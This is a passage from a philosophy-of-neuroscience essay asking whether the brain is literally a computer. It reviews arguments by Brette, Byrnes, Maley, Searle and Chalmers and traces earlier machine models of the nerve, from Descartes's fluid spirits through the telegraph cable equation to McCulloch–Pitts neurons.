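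Brette (2022) argues in *Brains as Computers* that a computer of any kind, whether electronic, analog or quantum, is a thing that someone can program. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the brain was literally a computer, but he also believed that a separate mind programmed it. Without such a mind, it is hard to say what the program is. It might be the set of synaptic strengths, but then the rest of the brain should be fixed hardware that acts on them, whereas living tissue continually rebuilds all of its parts. Somebody or something would also have to be able to change the program at will. A cat can't program itself to play chess, although an observer able to rewire its brain could perhaps program it to do so.

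Marcus replies to the standard objections by pointing out that computers are more varied than critics suppose. Desktop machines have always done several things at once, graphics processors do many more at once, and most early computers were analog. He and two colleagues suggested that a better starting point is the field programmable gate array, a chip with many small logic blocks that engineers can configure separately. He doesn't think the brain is literally such a chip, but he expects it to have a similar stock of basic operations, such as storing a sequence or routing a signal.

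Even the comparison with parallel machines has limits. Matassi and Martinez note in *The brain-computer analogy* that the number of independent units in brains and computers differs by a factor of a million or more. A computer's processors are also general-purpose, while areas of the brain specialise, and the brain's signals are noisy. Marcus's reply is reasonable, but he drops the comparison with serial machines and defends one of the weaker claims.

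A person can behave like a serial machine. Anyone who does long division on paper follows instructions one at a time, and people who did such calculations for a living were once called "computers". Searle grants that long division is algorithmic. The claim that the brain recognises a face in the same way, without our noticing, goes further.

### A machine that runs an algorithm

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doesn't call the brain a computer in the everyday sense, but he says it "is a machine that runs an algorithm". A mechanical adder's construction fixes what it calculates, so it makes no sense to ask which part is hardware and which is software, and he thinks the brain is similar. Some watches likewise use only gears to keep the right date for centuries, including leap years. Byrnes also sees the old comparisons of the brain to clockwork and telephone exchanges as attempts to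 express the same idea.

Noise, embodiment and learning are familiar objections to this claim, but they aren't evidence against it. Algorithms can use random numbers and continuous quantities, take inputs from a body and send outputs to it, and do different calculations in different circumstances. This breadth could suggest that the claim excludes nothing, an objection Byrnes answers with a thought experiment.

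Byrnes estimates that about 0.2 percent of the neurons in the human central nervous system interact physically or chemically with the rest of the body and the outside world. Most of these are the roughly 200 million cells of the retina, and a much smaller number drive the muscles. He imagines removing the other 99.8 percent and connecting the remaining cells by radio to a computer outside the body. If the computer were fast enough and had the right program, he says, the person would be just as competent and just as likely to have descendants. A computer couldn't replace a spleen this way, because a spleen has to filter blood.

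Byrnes's test allows only a computer and a radio link as the replacement for an organ. One of his readers objected that doctors already replace other organs with machines, such as artificial hearts, dialysis machines and insulin pumps. A dialysis machine fails the test because blood has to flow through it. An insulin pump passes only in part, since a computer in another city could work out the dose, but the device that delivers the insulin has to be attached to the patient.

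Another reader complained that Byrnes never defined "algorithm". A knotted wire whose surface repels itself may work itself loose, but it's not obvious whether it has run an algorithm for untying knots. Byrnes replied that an algorithm is an information-processing task that a Turing machine could do. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by fixed rules. He also pointed to whatever algorithms textbooks discuss, now or in the future. Just as we need both biology and the principles of cameras to understand the eye, he said, we need both biology and the principles in those textbooks to understand the brain. He doesn't think anyone had to write the brain's algorithm down first, since nobody wrote down the eye's optics first either. His answer helps us know where to look for explanations, but including future textbooks leaves the definition rather open-ended.

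The same reader also argued that nothing follows about how the brain computes. If the brain used a quantum procedure that an ordinary computer could reproduce only with 100,000 times the effort, the replacement would still work in principle, but the brain would be nothing like an ordinary computer. The reader thought Byrnes was just applying Turing's ideas to brains. Byrnes more or less agreed, and said he wasn't writing for anyone who found this obvious.

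I think this last objection limits what the thought experiment can prove. If the replacement worked, it would show that the brain's job, unlike the spleen's, is to turn incoming signals into the right outgoing signals, and that anything that does this could take its place. But it would not show that the brain does this by running an algorithm, because a good enough simulation of any other process would pass the same test.

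### Laws and steps

Brette uses a stricter, textbook definition, in which an algorithm is a sequence of steps, built from a finite set of elementary operations, that turns an input into an output. The planets move according to laws of motion, but they don't carry out a sequence of operations, so the solar system doesn't run an algorithm. He says the same of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952 that describes how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes.

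A much simpler equation is enough to show the difference. Push the membrane slightly away from its resting voltage and let V be the remaining distance from rest. To a first approximation,

dV/dt = −V/τ,

so V shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. The constant τ says how slowly, and 10 milliseconds is a realistic value. A programmer who wants to simulate this chooses a small time step Δt and repeats the instruction

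new V = V − (Δt/τ) × V.

If the voltage starts at 10 millivolts, the program gives 9 millivolts after one step of 1 millisecond. Two steps of half a millisecond give 9.03, which is closer to the exact answer of about 9.05. The program is an algorithm, but the programmer chose the size of the step, and nothing in the membrane corresponds to it. Being able to compute the voltage doesn't mean that the membrane computes it.

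Anyone who says that the brain runs algorithms therefore has to find elementary operations in the brain. This is easy in a network of idealised on-off neurons, where each neuron performs a simple logical operation on its inputs. Real circuits may or may not divide up so neatly, and Brette thinks that the neuroscientist David Marr had limited success in describing vision as a series of well-defined operations. A circuit would count against the claim if researchers could explain what it does from its physical laws but could find no stable parts or stages that do identifiable pieces of the work. The claim could also be right about some circuits and wrong about others, and nobody has established or refuted it for the brain in general.

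### Analog computing and the moth

Some of this dispute comes from treating digital computers as the only kind. Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, points out that people computed with slide rules long before they had electronic machines. A slide rule represents a number by a length and has no digits to manipulate. A digital circuit might represent 86 as 1010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0, while an analog circuit could represent it with a single component at 86 volts.

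To cover both digital and analog computation, Maley says that a physical system computes if it has a mechanism that manipulates representations, and if that mechanism responds to and changes only the property that does the representing. In the digital and analog circuits, this property is voltage. Some changes to a representation are therefore not computations. If someone rubs out the top half of "86" on a blackboard, what remains looks a bit like "00", but nobody has calculated anything. Warming a circuit with a hair dryer isn't a computation either.

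By Maley's criterion, the marble adder computes, because the positions of its toggles stand for digits and the marbles change those positions. A deadbolt also has two positions and switches between them by a rule, but they don't stand for anything, so it doesn't compute. A stomach doesn't compute either, because the food its acid changes doesn't represent anything.

Maley's example from biology is the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by echolocation. The moth's ear produces electrical pulses that become more frequent as the bat's cries get louder. The moth steers away from the sound when the pulse rate is low, but does something more drastic when it is high, such as folding its wings and dropping. According to Maley, the pulse rate represents how close the bat is, and the moth's neurons use that rate to select a response. He calls this representation analog because one quantity stands for another.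 He thinks brains probably compute in this way, though he allows for other kinds of computation. He also says that neurons, like other living cells, do much that has nothing to do with computing.

Maley's claim could turn out to be false of the moth, either because the pulse rate represents nothing or because the circuit responds to some other property of the pulses. Experiments can test the second possibility. The first is harder to settle, and Maley concedes that neuroscientists differ over what they call a representation.

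Brette would object to this. Neuroscientists often say that the brain computes where a sound comes from. He argues that if they mean only that we can tell where it comes from, they should say so, and that if they mean the output is a representation, they need to explain what makes it correct or incorrect. We can at least begin to answer that for the moth. If a loudspeaker imitated a nearby bat, the moth would presumably dive although no bat was there, and it seems natural to say that the signal from its ear was incorrect. It's less clear what would count as a mistake for a neuron in the human brain that is many connections away from any sense organ.

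### Information and simulation

The claim that the brain processes information sounds safer, but its meaning depends on what counts as information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes four notions. In physics, any difference between two states of a system can count as information. Nobody could refute the claim in this sense, but the stomach also processes information whenever its contents change. In communication theory, information measures how well one can infer what was sent from what arrived. In a third sense, a signal carries information about whatever it reliably goes with, as smoke does about fire. The fourth notion is meaning in the ordinary sense, which a sentence has even when it is false.

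The claim that the brain processes information is true under the physicist's notion, but it tells us almost nothing about the brain as a whole. The notions based on correlation are more useful when applied to a particular part, because experiments can test the claim. If the pulses in the moth's auditory nerve had stayed the same whatever the bat did, experimenters would have found that they carried no information about the bat. But stomach acidity also correlates with what a person has eaten, so correlation alone does not distinguish brains from stomachs. To make a substantial claim about brains, people usually need something like Maley's representations as well.

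The claim that a computer could simulate the brain distinguishes the brain from other things even less. Searle denies that the brain is a digital computer in any interesting sense, but he readily agrees that a computer could simulate it, just as a computer can simulate the weather or the pattern of airline flights over Latin America. To refute the claim, someone would have to show that the brain does something no computer could calculate. A few people have suggested that it does, but no one has shown it convincingly.

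Being able to simulate a stomach doesn't make it a computer, and it would be just as wrong to infer that a brain is a computer because we can simulate it. Byrnes's thought experiment avoids this mistake because he asks whether the computer could take over the organ's job. A simulated brain with the right connections might be able to move a real arm, but a simulated stomach couldn't digest real food.

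### The wall that runs a word processor

Searle has an objection that threatens the stronger claims too. People usually say that a physical object runs a program if its physical states can be matched with the program's states, but there are enormously many ways to match them. Searle said that by that standard the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it had the same structure as the program. A large enough wall would be running every program, including any program in the brain. We would then learn nothing about brains from being told that they compute. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* updates the example to a piece of the Berlin Wall that runs Microsoft Word.

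The philosopher Hilary Putnam turned a similar thought into a proof, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out and criticises. Take a rock and a very simple abstract machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07. It is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside influences keep altering it slightly. Call its condition during the first minute s₁, during the second s₂, and so on up to s₇. Now define

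a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇,
b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

During those seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, it has done exactly what the machine does. The trick works for any machine of this kind, however many states it has, as long as it takes no input.

Chalmers replies that a machine is more than the sequence of states it happens to go through, because its rules also determine what it would have done in other conditions. Putnam's construction doesn't guarantee that the rock would still have gone on to the right state if it had been a little warmer at 12:03. And if the machine's rules take it from state C to state D, the rock must have a state corresponding to C that would reliably cause one corresponding to D, even if C never comes up in those seven minutes. A marble adder meets this condition because dropping in a marble adds one to whatever number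 its toggles are set to.

Chalmers also finds loopholes in his own reply. A rock that contains something like a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and something like a dial, which stays wherever it is set, satisfies the stricter condition for every machine without inputs. He concludes that such machines are too simple to describe a mind. The condition is harder to satisfy for machines with inputs, but a system that records every input and gives the right outputs can still do so.

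Chalmers therefore moves to machines whose states have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and rules specify how each part depends on the others. To fake such a machine, every region would have to keep a record of the previous state of all the regions. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start, which is more than any wall could store. Chalmers admits that his account still counts some absurdly large imaginary systems as implementing these machines. He also admits that it may be too strict about separate regions, since ordinary computers move their data around in memory.

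On this account a stomach still computes something, because any object implements a machine with only one state. Chalmers doesn't mind, since very few objects implement any given complicated machine. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini wants to exclude the stomach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of computing. It processes something, such as voltages, pulses or toggle positions, by rules that depend only on differences within whatever is processed, so a system made of other materials could follow the same rules. The function of a stomach's parts is to digest food, which depends on the chemistry. Piccinini can also explain mistakes. If a toggle sticks and the adder turns 3 into 6, he can say that it has added wrongly, whereas if we only match up states, we might have to say that it has correctly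 calculated something else.

Searle expected such replies. He thought a tighter definition could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs WordStar, but a deeper problem would remain. Physics contains no symbols, and a state is a symbol only because some observer treats it as one. This is a fair point about the marble adder, whose toggles stand for numbers because people read them that way. It is less convincing about the moth, whose survival depends on whether its pulse rate tracks the approach of bats, even if nobody is watching. How the moth's circuit would respond to a higher rate is also a physical fact, just like how a heart valve responds to higher pressure. *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?* gives a different reply, that even if every system performed every computation, scientists could still have good reasons to choose one computational description over another.

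Tim Maudlin doubts that state changes that never happen could affect what a system experiences, as does Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Their doubts concern whether computation is enough for consciousness, which is a separate question from whether computation explains what brains do.

### Only a matter of words?

The neuroscientists Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap argued in 2022 that the whole dispute is about the meaning of the word "computer". They say that computer scientists use it for physical machinery that could in theory compute any function for which there is an algorithm. A human brain qualifies, since a person with enough time, paper and patience could work through any program by hand. Outside computer science, they say, people mean something like a laptop, which handles discrete symbols in sequence, and a brain is clearly not that. Whether brains are literally computers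 or not much like them therefore depends on the definition, and Richards and Lillicrap think researchers should say which one they are using and get on with their work.

Brette answers that the phrase "in theory" hides the difficulty. Given enough electronic components, someone could in theory build a circuit for any computable function, but a pile of components is not a computer because it has no way to turn instructions into the right circuit. He thinks the words matter because they carry assumptions. "Algorithm" suggests elementary operations and "computation" suggests representations, and people who use the words loosely never show that the brain has either.

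Richards and Lillicrap are right that two people can agree about every fact and still disagree about the sentence "the brain is a computer". But their definition, which requires a computer to be universal, doesn't settle much of what neuroscientists want to know. The marble adder fails because it can only add, and a person passes by doing sums on paper, which tells us little about how the same person catches a ball. Maley also notes that analog computers need not be universal, or programmable as Brette requires, though people have always called them computers.

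The claim most worth judging is that neural circuits carry out algorithms, and that these algorithms explain how the brain functions. From here on, "the computer model" means this claim. The algorithms may be parallel, noisy or analog, and nobody has to have written them. But a process doesn't count as an algorithm just because it obeys laws, or digestion would count too. Anyone who proposes an algorithm for a circuit has to specify its inputs, its outputs and which parts of the circuit carry out which steps. For the moth, that would mean finding the cells that respond differently to low and high pulse rates, and predicting how the moth will fly when an experimenter silences them. Supporters of dynamical and embodied approaches doubt that algorithms are the right way to explain much of what brains do.

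## What each earlier machine model got wrong and what was kept

Searle's list, like most such lists, gives little more than a machine and a famous name for each entry. To tell whether anything survived the move to the next machine, we also need to know what each model's supporters claimed about nerves or thought, and what persuaded people to give the model up.

### Fluid in the nerves

In the second century the Greek physician Galen taught that "spirits" travel from the brain to the muscles through hollow nerves. He never explained what the spirits were made of or how they caused movement, and over the next 1,500 years the idea led to no important discovery.

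Descartes turned it into something people could test. In a treatise he finished around 1633, he compared the body to the statues in royal gardens, which moved, struck poses and sang when water ran through their pipes. He took the spirits to be a very fine fluid, like a wind or a flame, that fills the cavities of the brain. In his account, when a foot comes too close to a fire, the heat pulls on a thin thread inside the nerve, which opens a pore in the brain. Spirits then rush down the nerve into the muscles that pull the foot away. Descartes dropped his plans to publish when he saw how the Church treated Galileo, and the treatise came out in 1662, after his death.

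If Descartes was right, a muscle should need its connection to the brain to contract, and it should swell as spirits flow into it. The Dutch naturalist Jan Swammerdam soon tested both predictions on frogs. In Paris in 1664 he showed that a frog could still swim without its heart but not without its brain, as Descartes would have expected. But when Swammerdam stroked the end of a cut nerve with his scalpel, the muscle contracted, although no spirits could reach it from the brain. A defender could reply that some spirits remained in the cut nerve, so the prediction about swelling matters more.

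To test whether muscles swell when they contract, Swammerdam sealed one in an airtight glass syringe with a drop of water in the narrow end. A swelling muscle would have pushed the drop outwards. With a whole frog's heart, the drop moved clearly inwards at each beat, probably because the heart squeezed air trapped in its chambers. With a thigh muscle, it hardly moved. Swammerdam explained away the thigh result because the experiment was delicate and the muscle had lost its blood supply. In *Proefnemingen van de particuliere beweeging der spieren in de kikvorsch*, his account of the frog experiments, he concluded that contracting muscles take up less space. He was right that they don't swell but wrong that they shrink. *Early Nerve Studies*, a recent book chapter, credits him with showing that a muscle's volume doesn't change, which is true but isn't what he believed.

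Others tried the experiment on people. The Royal Society's *Experiment involving animal muscles*, a catalogue entry for a 1669 drawing, describes a metal case that held a man's arm in water, with a thin glass pipe to show any change in volume.

Even so, belief in the spirits lasted for decades more. Swammerdam's full account appeared only in 1737, more than fifty years after his death, and even his editor, the physician Herman Boerhaave, still believed in them. One reason was that nobody had a better explanation. Swammerdam compared the nerve signal to the vibration that runs along a plank when someone taps one end, but this suggested no further experiments. In 1791 Luigi Galvani reported that electricity makes a frog's muscles contract, and argued that the body's own signal is electrical. According to *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, he had won over most doubters by the first half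 of the nineteenth century, and people stopped thinking of nerves as hollow tubes and muscles as inflatable.

Descartes was wrong about the threads, the pores and the fluid, but physiologists kept the reflex, in which a stimulus travels inwards and a movement follows without any decision. The reflex outlived his explanation of it, much as Laplace's correction to the speed of sound outlived the caloric he explained it with. Physiologists also kept Swammerdam's frog muscle with its nerve attached, which came from an attempt to test the model rather than from the model itself, and used it to study nerves for the next two centuries.

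### Clocks, mills and steam engines

Nicolaus Steno, a Danish anatomist and a friend of Swammerdam, also thought that the brain was a machine. He concluded that the only way to understand it was to "dismantle it piece by piece", as Cowles quotes him, and to see what the pieces can do separately and together. This method doesn't depend on what the pieces are made of.

Other writers made claims about the pieces. UC San Diego's *Using Metaphors to Understand the Brain*, a set of course slides, mentions the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought ideas result from tiny mechanical motions in the head. It also quotes Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who in 1748 called the human body "a machine that winds its own springs". Anatomists never found the springs, and electrical signals made them unnecessary. But this version of the clockwork model was so vague that no single observation refuted it. Biologists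 still use Steno's method, though it works best when each part has its own job, which may not be true everywhere in the brain.

The mill on Searle's list dates from 1714, when Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until they could walk around inside it as in a mill. He said they would find parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. This objection to machine models of thought is weaker than it looks, because visitors to a giant marble adder would also see only marbles and toggles, but with some patience they could work out that it adds. The objection is harder to answer if "perception" means conscious experience, because nobody knows what the visitors should look for.

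No physiologist of note seems to have proposed that the brain contains pistons or works like a steam engine. Marcus lists a steam engine under Freud's name. The idea may come from Freud's view that people can hold down an unacceptable desire for only so long, which UC San Diego's slides compare to steam pressure, but that view is about desires rather than nerves. Freud had earlier tried to explain the mind by the behaviour of neurons, in an 1895 draft where some quantity flows through the cells and fills them, so Searle's "hydraulic and electromagnetic" is more accurate.

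Steam engineers did contribute an instrument. Helmholtz adapted the device they used to trace the pressure in a cylinder so that he could record a frog muscle's contraction as a curve.

Epstein's history has a smaller mistake. It connects Descartes with spring-driven automata, but his account of nerves relied on statues driven by water.

### Helmholtz times a nerve

Swammerdam thought the nerve signal was so fast that it could be called instantaneous, and nobody managed to time it until Helmholtz did in January 1850. He used a method devised for measuring the speed of bullets, in which a current pushes a needle further the longer it flows. The current started when he gave a frog's nerve an electric shock and stopped when the muscle twitched and broke the circuit. He shocked the nerve first close to the muscle and then further away, and subtracted one time from the other to find how long the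 signal took to travel the extra length of nerve.

For 50 to 60 millimetres of nerve the difference was between 0.0014 and 0.0020 of a second. The extremes work out at

50 mm / 0.0020 s = 25 metres a second,
60 mm / 0.0014 s = 43 metres a second,

and the figure that historians usually give is about 27, roughly the speed of a car on a main road. Helmholtz also tried the method on people, who had to react to a weak shock on the toe or the lower back, and got about 60 metres a second. Other researchers soon got 34 and 26, so his figure for people was much less secure.

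Helmholtz and many of his contemporaries compared nerves to telegraph lines, and the comparison helped him divide a reaction into three stages. A signal travels to the brain, the brain spends some time on "perceiving and willing", and a message travels out to the muscle. He estimated that the middle stage took about a tenth of a second. Psychologists still time mental processes by changing one stage of a task and comparing the total times.

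But the signal's speed was also evidence against the telegraph model. Electricity runs along an overhead wire many thousands of times faster than 27 metres a second, so a nerve can't be a wire with a current running from end to end. In the late 1860s Julius Bernstein, who had studied under Helmholtz, measured the electrical pulse itself and found that it travelled at the same speed as the signal. He argued that each stretch of membrane sets off the next. A 2022 American Scientist review of a book on Hodgkin and Huxley's work also stresses that nerve fibres aren't simple conductors like copper telegraph wires.

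### From the Atlantic cable to the nerve fibre

Undersea cables turned out to be a much better comparison than overhead wires. In the early 1850s telegraph operators noticed that sharp signals came out of long undersea cables late and blurred. The historian Bruce Hunt explains in *Lord Cable* (2004) that Michael Faraday traced the problem to capacitance, the ability to store charge. Each cable was a copper wire in rubbery insulation, surrounded by seawater, and the wire had to fill with charge before a steady current could flow.

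William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out the mathematics in a letter of 1854, which he published the following year in *The Theory of the Electric Telegraph*. Write V for the voltage at distance x along the wire, i for the current, r for the resistance of each unit of length and c for its capacitance. Current flows from high voltage to low, and the wire's resistance limits it:

i = −(1/r) ∂V/∂x.

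If more current enters a short stretch of wire than leaves it, charge builds up there and the voltage rises:

c ∂V/∂t = −∂i/∂x.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

rc ∂V/∂t = ∂²V/∂x².

The left side contains the rate at which the voltage changes at a point. The right side is positive where the voltage is lower than the average of the voltages on either side, so dips fill in and peaks flatten out. Thomson noticed that the same equation, which Joseph Fourier had already solved, describes how heat spreads along an iron bar. Under this equation, the delay grows with the square of the cable's length, so doubling the length quadruples the delay.

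This was bad news for the company planning to lay a cable across the Atlantic. Its electrician, a surgeon named Wildman Whitehouse, called Thomson's law "a fiction of the schools". The 1858 cable carried about a tenth of a word a minute, according to *The maths behind the trans-Atlantic telegraph cable* (2017). It failed within weeks, partly because Whitehouse had damaged the insulation with large jolts of current.

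A nerve fibre has the same layout as an undersea cable. The salty fluid inside the fibre takes the place of the copper, the membrane takes the place of the insulation, and the fluid outside the cell takes the place of the sea. But the membrane leaks. If r_m is the membrane's resistance for a unit length of fibre, a current of V/r_m escapes through each unit of length, and the second equation needs an extra term:

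c_m ∂V/∂t + V/r_m = −∂i/∂x.

Here c_m is the capacitance of the membrane, and V is now the distance from the resting voltage. With r_i for the resistance of the fluid inside, the same substitution as before gives the cable equation for a nerve:

λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V, where λ = √(r_m/r_i) and τ = r_m c_m.

*Electric Stimulation of the Retina* (2010) calls λ the length constant and τ the membrane time constant. If the voltage is the same all along the fibre, the left side is zero and we are back at dV/dt = −V/τ, the simple decay equation for a membrane. If we instead hold one end at a fixed voltage and wait, V drops to 37 percent of its value over each distance λ. Lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh use typical values for which λ = √(25d), with λ and the fibre's diameter d both in centimetres. A fibre 10 thousandths of a millimetre thick then has a length constant of about 1.6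 millimetres. (The notes print 0.7, which doesn't follow from their own formula.)

Such a signal can't get far. Less than 0.2 percent of it is left after a centimetre, and a nerve from the toe to the spine is about a hundred times longer. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley solved this problem in 1952. *Atomic Biology, Electrostatics, and Ionic Channels* (2008) describes how they used one theory for the cable and another for the current through the membrane. To the constant leak they added sodium and potassium currents that depend on the voltage, so the fibre renews the pulse as it travels. The delay then grows in proportion to the distance, as in a burning fuse, rather than to its square.

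Hodgkin and Huxley's equation resembles Thomson's because it descends from it. *Linear Cable Theory* traces the equation from Thomson, through the physiologist Ludimar Hermann and others, to work on single fibres in the 1930s and 1940s. Around 1900, Hermann and others pictured a nerve as a conducting core inside a thin sheath. In 1945 the Royal Society asked the physiologist A. V. Hill to review a paper by Hodgkin and William Rushton on the electrical constants of a crustacean's nerve. Hill recommended it for publication, but called his own mathematics "too rusty" and wanted someone who knew electrical cable theory to check the paper (*Referee's report by Archibald Vivian Hill*, 1945).

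This is the only case among the old machine models where a later theory contains the earlier one as a limit. As the membrane's resistance r_m grows, the leak shrinks, and a nerve whose membrane did not leak would obey Thomson's equation exactly. In the same way, the earth's surface would get closer to flat as its radius R grew. Engineers later added inductance, a circuit's tendency to oppose changes in current. *Testing quantum-like markers in neural dynamics* (2025) distinguishes that fuller "telegrapher's equation" from the cable equation for nerves, which leaves out inductance, as Thomson's did.

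The telegraph deserves special credit as a model of the nerve, even though Thomson wasn't thinking about nerves and the same equation describes a hot iron bar. The cable and the nerve both have a resistance and a capacitance that an experimenter can measure with electrodes, while the bar shares only the form of the equation. This also makes it hard to argue that physiologists kept the equation only because it was convenient.

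*About Electrotonus* (2026) questions whether the cable equation describes the mechanism by which weak signals spread along a nerve. *The wave nature of the action potential* proposes a more general theory of nerve pulses and derives the usual cable equation from it by making several simplifications. Even if that theory replaced the standard one, the cable equation would still hold as an approximation.

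### The telephone exchange

A telegraph line joins two fixed places, so it doesn't explain how the same signal can make a person do different things. Someone who picks up a hot pan may drop it, or may put it down carefully because dinner is in it. A telephone exchange suggests how this could happen, since it can connect an incoming line to any of many outgoing ones. The statistician Karl Pearson used the comparison in 1892. In 1896 the philosopher Henri Bergson called the brain a kind of central telephone exchange, which puts calls through or makes them wait.

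The telephone exchange also suited the early psychology of learning. If a bell regularly rings before a dog gets its food, the bell alone will make the dog's mouth water, as though someone had connected a new line from the ears to the salivary glands. But an exchange with no incoming calls should be quiet, and brains are active even without input. In 1929 the German psychiatrist Hans Berger published scalp recordings that showed waves of about ten a second in people resting with their eyes closed. Two years later Edgar Adrian and Frederik Buytendijk recorded slow electrical waves from a goldfish's brainstem after removing it from the fish. The waves came at about the rate at which a goldfish moves its gills, although the brainstem could no longer receive signals from the body.

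Learning was also a problem for the telephone-exchange model. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without a reward. When food appeared at the end on the eleventh day, these rats almost at once made as few mistakes as rats that had found food there every day. They had evidently learned the layout before they were rewarded, which is hard to explain if rewards make the connections. Tolman later wrote that the brain was more like a map room than an old-fashioned telephone exchange.

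Some defenders of the telephone-exchange model added lines that called each other inside the exchange, and lines that rewired themselves. No real exchange did these things, so by then the model explained very little. It left behind the idea that the brain can route one signal to different places, and the question of how the brain selects the route. Anatomists were already tracing the brain's connections under the microscope and did not need the model for that.

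The most solid result to come from the telephone exchange was about machines. In 1938 the engineer Claude Shannon showed that circuits built from telephone relays obey the rules of logic. Two switches in a row act as a logical "and", letting current through only if both are closed, while two side by side act as an "or", letting it through if either is closed.

### A neuron that does logic

Five years later the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts proposed that neurons follow the same rules. A neuron either fires a pulse or doesn't, so they treated a pulse as "true" and silence as "false". In their model, time advances in equal steps, and a neuron fires if the number of pulses that reached it in the previous step meets its threshold. A pulse on an inhibitory connection prevents it from firing.

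Take a neuron with two inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2. If each input is 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't, the neuron fires one step later if A + B ≥ 2.

| A | B | A + B | Does the neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The neuron fires only if A and B both fired, so it computes the logical operation AND. With a threshold of 1, it would fire if either did, which is OR. Inhibition provides NOT, so a network of such neurons can work out whether any statement built from "and", "or" and "not" is true. The 1943 paper meets the demand for a definite algorithm because it specifies the inputs, the outputs and which part carries out each step.

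The model was wrong about real neurons in ways that people partly knew already. In the 1920s Adrian had found that a stronger stimulus makes a sensory nerve fire more often, so the firing rate carries information that a single true or false doesn't. Neurons also have no common clock, and a neuron's threshold rises briefly after it fires.

Another mistake in McCulloch and Pitts's model was that its neuron just counts the pulses in each step, so it can't respond differently to the same inputs in a different order. Wilfrid Rall applied cable theory, which uses the telegraph's equation, to dendrites, a neuron's input branches. In an example from his *Core Conductor Theory and Cable Properties of Neurons*, inputs arrive one after another at four places along a branch. If the input furthest from the cell body comes first, the effects reach the cell body at about the same time and add up to a higher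 peak than if the nearest comes first. A real neuron's response can therefore depend on the order of its inputs.

Researchers kept the unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. They soon dropped the emphasis on logic, according to UC San Diego's slides, and Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s had connections whose strengths changed with learning. Deep networks descend from the perceptron. The theorem about networks and logic is still true, but because it is mathematics, it would be true even if brains contained no such networks.

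John von Neumann's comparison has held up better. He was one of the main designers of the stored-program computer. In *The Computer and the Brain*, published in 1958 after his death, he described the brain as a mixture of digital and analog, because nerve pulses look digital at first sight but their frequency also represents quantities. He estimated that the brain works to a precision of only two or three decimal digits. In a long calculation, where each step uses the last result, errors of that size would soon build up and make the answer useless. He therefore expected the brain to do many short calculations in parallel, unlike the computers of his day.

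His figures for size and memory were less successful. He assumed 10 billion neurons, where the present count is 86 billion, and supposed that each takes in 14 bits a second for 60 years and that nothing is ever truly forgotten:

14 × 10¹⁰ bits a second × 2 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

Spread over 100 trillion connections, this is nearly 3 million bits for each one, while modern estimates are more like a handful.

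Others were less careful about the differences. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon began to think of people and computers as symbol-handling systems in 1954, the summer he learned to program. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, quote his explanation of why a program that simulated human learning did one thing at a time. Computers are serial devices, he wrote, so "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". Searle complained about this habit. The serial version of the computer model is also the one that failed most clearly.

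### People as the first computers

Influence also ran from people to machines. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used Adam Smith's principle of the division of labour to produce an enormous set of mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into instructions, and a much larger group, most of whom knew little mathematics, only added and subtracted.

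The method of differences made this possible. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and these gaps grow by 2 each time. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 7 to get 9, then adds 9 to 16 to get 25, without multiplying. Charles Babbage saw that if the workers needed to know so little, a machine could do their job, and he designed his difference engine to build up tables in the same way. Alan Turing also based his idealised computer on a person who follows rules with pencil and paper. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that Simon later reversed the comparison, using a machine that others had modelled on people to explain people.

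Two years after McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron, von Neumann used it to describe a planned computer, the EDVAC. His 1945 report became the best-known early description of a stored-program computer. Citing their 1943 paper, he described the machine's logical parts as idealised neurons and argued for building them from vacuum tubes, the electronic switches of the day.

This history weakens the fad argument's third premise, that people compare the brain with a computer only because the computer is their most advanced machine. Nobody designed the telephone exchange to imitate thought, whereas a computer imitates at least deliberate calculation, though that is only a small part of what brains do. The borrowing also makes some of the likeness between brains and computers weaker evidence. If computers resemble networks of logical neurons, they do so partly because von Neumann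 described them that way.

### How much survived

| Model and who held it | What they claimed | What counted against it | What people kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid: Descartes | Spirits flow through hollow nerves and inflate muscles | Contracting muscles don't swell | The reflex, and the frog muscle with its nerve |
| Clockwork: Steno, Hobbes, La Mettrie | The brain is a mechanism, and thought comes from its moving parts | Anatomists found no springs, and the signals were electrical | Steno's method of studying the parts |
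| Telegraph: Helmholtz | Nerves carry messages as wires do | The signal is slow, and the fibre renews it | The cable equation, and the timing of mental stages |
| Telephone exchange: Pearson, Bergson | The brain connects incoming lines to outgoing ones | Brains are active without input, and rats learn without reward | Routing, as a question about the brain |
| Early computer: McCulloch and Pitts, Simon | Neurons do logic in fixed steps, and thought is serial | Firing rates, no common clock, and many regions active at once | The threshold unit, and the theorem about logic |

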